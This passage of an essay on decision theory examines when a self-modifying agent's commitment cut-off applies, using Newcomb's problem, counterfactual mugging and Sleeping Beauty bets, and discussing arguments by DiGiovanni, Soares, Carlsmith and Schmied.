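Defenders of the cut-off can say that 7am matters only because the time of the parent's rewrite determined which forecasts and copies the rewrite could affect. Similarly, sprinklers installed at noon protect a building only against fires that start after noon. An evidential parent can defend its limit in much the same way, since what its choice is evidence about depends on what it has already learned.

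An example from an online debate makes the successor's "magic moment", as Arbital calls it, look odd. A woman adopts Son-of-CDT on her 20th birthday, and she and her friends later face a problem in which they would all do better by coordinating. She cooperates with them to the extent that they came to think alike during the summer after her birthday. She ignores the summer before it, the childhood and teachers they shared, and the faculties they have in common as human beings, though these may be much better reasons to expect their choices to match.

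The objection is sharper for two programs that differ only in when they rewrote themselves. Suppose one did so at 7am and the other at 9am, and a predictor with 99% accuracy scanned both at 8am. By noon their code is identical except for the time written into the cut-off. In Newcomb's problem, the 7am program takes one box for an expected $990,000, while the 9am program takes both for an expected $11,000. A critic would say that the programs don't differ at noon in any way that should matter.

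A causalist will answer that the cut-off can be justified. The scan of the earlier program found a one-boxing rule that its parent had put there for the predictor to find. The scan of the later program found CDT and a tendency to replace it an hour later, and by 9am the parent could no longer affect that scan. The hour is irrelevant only if all that matters is whether the forecast tracks the act. Proponents of LDT believe this, but causalists think it also matters whether the choice causes the forecast, which depends on the hour. In this form, the criticism therefore assumes that logical dependence counts.

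The same assumption lies behind a discussion of *Can you control the past*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A reader imagined two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who agree that they should precommit to one-boxing if they get the chance. They then realise that they can do it on the spot by deciding to, because the predictor has access to how they really decide. dxu replied that this helps only against predictors who examine them after the conversation. If a predictor examined them beforehand and correctly foresaw how the conversation would end, they would still take both boxes, which dxu doesn't think is sane. A causalist can reply that the conversation had no effect on the earlier forecast, however accurate it was.

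*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents a series of four problems and asks CDT's critics to say where they begin to disagree with CDT's advice. The first is the smoking lesion problem, where everyone seems to accept that advice. In the second, the lesion affects a person's decision rule rather than their desire to smoke. The third is a version of Newcomb's problem with a single prediction for all participants, and the fourth is the standard version. The paper argues that even functional decision theory should recommend smoking in the second problem, because the decisions of other people who share one's decision function are irrelevant to oneself.

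The second problem resembles that of a program with a cut-off, because an event before the choice helped determine which rule the agent uses. A proponent of LDT can agree about smoking in that problem and still take one box in the standard problem. A lesion may influence which rule someone follows, but unlike a predictor, it doesn't work out what that rule will recommend. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept that a calculation inside a predictor can depend on the agent's choice.

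Another criticism of the cut-off doesn't need that assumption. Part of CDT's appeal is the principle that nobody should make a choice that will definitely make things worse. Leaving $1,000 in the clear box breaks this principle, since the contents of the other box are already settled. A CDT agent obeys the principle when choosing an act but wants its successor to break it, because agents that always obey it do worse against predictors. Son-of-CDT therefore leaves the $1,000 if the scan came after the rewrite, so it can't appeal to the principle to explain why it takes the $1,000 if the scan came before. In both games the money is in plain view and the boxes are closed. Son-of-CDT treats them differently because of its parent's situation at 7am, which it is no longer in.

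A causalist may say that the successor doesn't need a reason for the cut-off. Schwarz describes commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without making a decision. On this view, Son-of-CDT is an automaton, and it is well designed for its causal parent's purposes. This is a good answer if the successor only plays a few games that the parent had in mind. It is less satisfying if the successor is an intelligent agent that reasons freely about everything else, yet has to let its maker's timetable determine whom it can cooperate with.

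### Moving the vantage point back

To avoid giving 7am special standing, a program could adopt at 7am the rule it would have wanted at 5am. At 5am, before the fork at 6am, it would have wanted both forks to cooperate, so the successor would cooperate too. A causal parent has no reason of its own to do this, because by 7am it can't affect the fork. It is also hard to see why a program that may go back two hours shouldn't go back further.

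DiGiovanni and a reader discussed this regress in 2024. DiGiovanni holds that an agent should become updateless only with respect to the beliefs it has when it makes the change. The reader imagined someone who isn't yet sure that being updateless is a good idea, but who resolves that, if further reflection favours it, they will adopt it using their present beliefs rather than the ones they have by then. When the time comes, this person could reason that they would have made the same resolution at 15 if they had known about the subject, and that their failure to do so was a mistake or a historical accident. The reader saw nothing to stop them from correcting it by acting as if they had made the resolution at 15.

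DiGiovanni replied that, from his present perspective, there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor who chose before knowing who he was might have preferred a different plan, but DiGiovanni is not that predecessor and nobody bound him to the plan. He also doubted that postponing the change would work. If the change is meant to preserve cooperation with agents whose beliefs are similar to one's own today, those beliefs may have diverged by the time the person makes it, and the choice may be much weaker evidence about what those agents do. Another participant asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to bind their later choices.

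Even childhood is too late for some predictions. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes during its life can affect this forecast, so CDT favours two-boxing from every vantage point after birth. One could instead imagine a vantage point before birth from which the agent can change its own genes. The table shows which forecasts a causal agent aged 30 would count from several vantage points, if different predictors used a brain scan taken at 20, essays written at 12, and DNA:

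| Vantage point | Brain scan at 20 | Essays at 12 | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age 30** | No | No | No |
| **Age 15** | Yes | No | No |
| **Birth** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Before conception, with imagined control of its genes** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The defence of the cut-off was that it records what the parent could affect when it chose. An agent that judges policies from the last vantage point, before its own conception, gives up that defence, because nobody ever occupies that vantage point and so no parent could have made the choice from it.

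An evidential agent can take one box from the DNA predictor without going back at all, since its choice is evidence about its genes. For this agent, going back mainly means setting aside what it has learned, and that can be expensive. Take the counterfactual mugging described earlier, with $100 at stake after heads and $10,000 after tails. Suppose the agent was certain at 15 that every coin is fair, and would have put any run of heads down to luck. By its beliefs at 15, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. At 30 it knows that Omega's coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000. By its present beliefs, before it sees the result of the toss, the policy is worth

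0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

An agent that still acts on the beliefs it had at 15 will pay anyway. A more open-minded teenager would have chosen a policy that allowed for evidence of bias, so how much an agent loses by going back to its earlier beliefs depends on how good those beliefs were.

The regress ends immediately if an agent considers only choices it actually has. At 7am the parent can choose how its successor will act, and its theory does not require it to honour the wishes of an earlier self that made no commitment. It knowingly gives up whatever it could have gained by being a different program before 7am. The regress also ends at the agent's first prior, because there are no earlier beliefs to go back to. An agent that stops there may have to act against much of what it now knows, based on probabilities it never had a chance to examine. Any point in between, such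 as one's fifteenth birthday, needs further justification.

Another suggestion is to drop the single vantage point. Agents that want to coordinate could base each agreement on what they commonly know about each other, so the cut-off would vary with the parties. A reader of *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* gives the example of an agent that knows the hundredth digit of π is odd. This agent sees no point in bargaining with a hypothetical agent that "knows" the digit is even. But an agent that doesn't know the digit has reason to consider both of them, and the agent that knows it is odd has reason to consider the ignorant one, so all three can take part in one agreement. The time of the rewrite no longer matters here, but an agent would still need some way to work out which agreements it is party to and how much weight to give each one.

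### Accepting losses from an earlier point of view

DiGiovanni's answer to the regress is part of a wider defence of evidential agents that update on what they observe, including on the fact that they exist and are awake. The usual objection to these agents is that someone can offer them a set of bets that loses money for certain. One such set uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one awakening after heads and two after tails. With convenient sums of money, the bets are:

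| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Offered once, on Sunday, before the toss** | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| **Offered at each awakening** | Loses $19 | Wins $6 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds, as thirders do. Since she follows EDT, she also reasons that if she takes the bet now, she takes it at every awakening, so tails would bring her $12 in total. She values the bet at

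2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19 ≈ $1.67

and takes it. If the coin lands heads, she wins $17 and loses $19. If it lands tails, she loses $14 and wins $12. Either way she ends up $2 poorer. If she had kept the probability of tails at one half when she woke, she would have valued the second bet at minus $3.50 and refused it.

DiGiovanni asks whether Beauty could have committed herself on Sunday. If so, under EDT she would have accepted the first bet and bound herself to refuse the second, avoiding the certain loss. If not, she never had a choice between whole plans. When she wakes, she has reason to think tails more likely, and the bet she is offered is good by her own standards. He compares this with counterfactual mugging, where one can consistently hold that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance, but should refuse if it has already been asked to pay.

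He also draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argued in 2015 that, for judging rationality, a person at different times is like a group of different people. Several people can each choose reasonably and still produce a result that is bad for all of them, and Hedden thinks the same can happen to one person over time. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* gives a reason to think plans and later choices can diverge in this way. The question of what to do if something turns out to be true covers a whole gamble, including outcomes that may never happen, whereas the question of what to do once it is true covers only what remains of the gamble.

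Beauty could avoid the loss by refusing to update when she wakes. DiGiovanni objects that her beliefs about the coin would then depend on her decision theory, and on whether she cares about the money she wins at her other awakening. He finds it bizarre to adjust beliefs about the world to suit views about how to act. A critic answers that Beauty counts the extra awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payoff, so at least one of her principles must be wrong. DiGiovanni replies that the principles have different purposes and that he has independent reasons for each.

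DiGiovanni's position is a consistent defence of the cut-off. When an agent can first bind itself matters because it determines which plans were open to it. But someone who wants to exploit the agent may be able to choose that time, for example by selling it the Sunday bet before it has thought about commitments. DiGiovanni can deny that either of the agent's choices is irrational. The agent will still be $2 poorer and so fail the third test, which means he has to reject that test.

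### The algorithm and the person

Some of the disagreement may concern who is choosing. *You're Not One "You"* suggests that functional decision theorists and their opponents often talk past each other. Nate Soares, who worked on functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, discusses who is choosing in an exchange with Carlsmith.

Soares distinguishes a whole person, with all their memories and passing thoughts, from the much smaller decision algorithm they use in a simple problem. An ordinary predictor doesn't contain a copy of the whole person, but it may well run or reason through the algorithm. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron who can't foresee what picture someone will draw but can easily tell whether they will take one box. He says that he, as a whole person, doesn't control the past, but that his decision algorithm has earlier instances and controls what comes after each of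 them.

He applies this to two people in a stag hunt, a game in which both do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. They may each recognise the game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. That calculation determines what both of them do, though neither controls the other. If they had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, their choices would depend on many details they don't share. Carlsmith asked whether a person controls the output of their algorithm. Soares replied that it is the other way round, since he can't make LDT recommend taking two boxes.

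Soares says that nobody can control anything that comes before their earliest instance. If he is right, the limit for the algorithm is its own earliest instance, which may come long before the person adopted any rule. If a predictor worked through the algorithm at 6am, its forecast falls within this limit even though the rewrite took place at 7am. Whether a forecast based on DNA does too depends on how the predictor uses the DNA. A predictor that could work out from the genes how the person would reason about the boxes would have run the algorithm, but one that had merely noticed that a certain gene is common among one-boxers would not.

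A reader replied with a version of Omicron who knows what CDT and LDT each recommend but can't predict which theory an undecided person will adopt. The person's choice of theory doesn't affect the probability that this Omicron has filled the opaque box, even through logical dependence, because the forecast doesn't reflect that choice. Adopting a rule of one-boxing against this Omicron therefore just costs $1,000. The undecided person has reason to adopt the successor of their undecided self, which may take both boxes, but not a purer form of LDT that ignores how it came about.

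Soares says that people still struggling with Newcomb's problem use much more of themselves in deciding than he does, so that "they" and "their algorithm" are almost the same thing. He has already been through that process and settled on LDT. Someone who has settled on a theory can say that its algorithm has many earlier instances, but a person still choosing between theories is using a different, more personal algorithm that may have none.

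The reply shows that a cut-off can reappear even if logical dependence counts in full, because the process that selects a rule differs from the rule it selects. This affects people more than programs. Few predictors could foresee how someone's philosophical reflections will turn out, but a scan of a deterministic program at 6am may contain everything needed to calculate which rule it will choose at 7am. If the predictor does that calculation, the process of choosing also has an earlier instance.

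### Different reasons, different limits

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks what could persuade someone who isn't already updateless to act as an updateless agent would. It finds four possible reasons, which lead to different limits. In counterfactual mugging, they have the following implications for an agent that meets Omega before it has made any commitment, and for one that already knows a mathematical fact on which the game depends:

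| Reason for acting as UDT recommends | Does it apply without an earlier commitment? | Does it cover a mathematical fact the agent already knows? |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent committed itself to the best policy beforehand** | No | No, only facts it didn't know when it made the commitment |
| **It cares about what happens in other possible worlds** | Yes, if it thinks the other world is likely enough to exist, but not under ordinary CDT | No, unless it also cares about impossible worlds |
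| **It thinks it may be Omega's simulation** | Yes, even under CDT | Unclear |
| **It rejects the other theories and adopts UDT outright** | Yes | Yes, if its prior still gives weight to the impossible case |

Only the first reason produces a cut-off at the moment of commitment, and even then the parent's theory matters. If Omega made its prediction before the commitment, Son-of-CDT refuses to pay, but Son-of-EDT can still pay.

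The second reason can lead an evidential agent to pay without any self-modification. After seeing heads, it may believe that in another world the coin landed tails and its counterpart receives $10,000 if it would pay. If the agent cares about that world, paying serves its present goals. But no such world exists if the game depends on a digit of π that the agent already knows. The post's author finds it nonsensical to care about an impossible world. An agent might believe that Omega has bet on the opposite parity of the digit somewhere else, but that is a belief about a real world.

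The possibility of being a simulation gives a causal agent a reason to pay, but a predictor such as Omega can remove that reason. If the agent wants paperclips, for example, Omega could simulate a version that wants staplers but uses the same algorithm, and still learn what the agent would do. A causal agent that knew this would refuse to pay, because the simulated version would have no reason to benefit the real one. A powerful agent may also take so much computation to simulate that Omega has to use a simplified version, whose choices might differ.

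The post treats commitment as relatively unproblematic, but says it can't justify ignoring anything the agent knew at the start. Even combined with the second and third reasons, it probably doesn't lead an agent to disregard mathematical facts it has always known. An agent that wants no cut-off would have to adopt UDT outright, then choose a prior and decide how far to disregard the results of its own calculations. The author thinks most of the case for UDT comes from the trouble updating theories have with bets like Beauty's. DiGiovanni considers the same bets and keeps updating, so the choice of cut-off depends partly on whether a loss that is certain only from an earlier point of view counts against an agent.

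### Keeping faith with a past self

In *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Elias Schmied suggests making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. A traveller rescued from the desert by a driver may then admit that paying the driver is now irrational, but pays out of loyalty to the earlier self who made the commitment. Schmied thus separates the question of what is rational from the question of how to bind one's future self.

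Schmied adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill to see how far this loyalty could go. A predictor, now dead, has left the last person in the universe two transparent boxes. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the right-hand box sets off a harmless glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty unless the predictor expected the person to take the right-hand box on seeing a real bomb in the left. The person sees a real bomb there. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box saves hours of cleaning at a tiny risk of burning to death, but a person who keeps to it after seeing the bomb will die.

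The cut-off keeps Son-of-CDT from taking the bomb only if the predictor studied the agent before the rewrite. If the predictor studied it afterwards, a causal parent that accepted the tiny risk would have adopted the same policy, and its successor would take the bomb too. A causalist who considers this choice insane therefore can't use it to show that a successor with a cut-off is more sensible than one without. The objection applies to binding commitments in general, and the cut-off only determines which predictors those commitments cover.

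In a comment on *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Dai declined to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, on which one should do what is rational at all times. Schmied has since said he thinks proponents of functional and updateless decision theory are right to call the locally irrational act correct, but haven't properly explained why. In his view, it makes little sense to discuss what is rational without discussing metaphysics.

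Loyalty to an earlier self also begins at a particular time. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes a resolute agent, which carries out a plan it made earlier, from an updateless agent, which chooses a policy from a specified point of view before its observations. The resolute agent must have made the plan, whereas the updateless agent can adopt a point of view from which it never made a choice. If Schmied's general commitment is a promise, it naturally explains the cut-off, because an agent can't break a promise before making it. If the commitment also covers commitments that the agent only *would* have made, the agent again has to decide how far back to go.

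Schmied thinks this ambiguity hardly matters for human beings. To exploit the cut-off, a predictor would need to have studied someone before they made the commitment, in enough detail to tell whether they would make it or adopt functional decision theory instead. These two choices are so similar that he finds such a predictor hard to imagine. A program's developers could make this prediction much more easily if they have kept its original code and can run it forward to see which rule it adopts.
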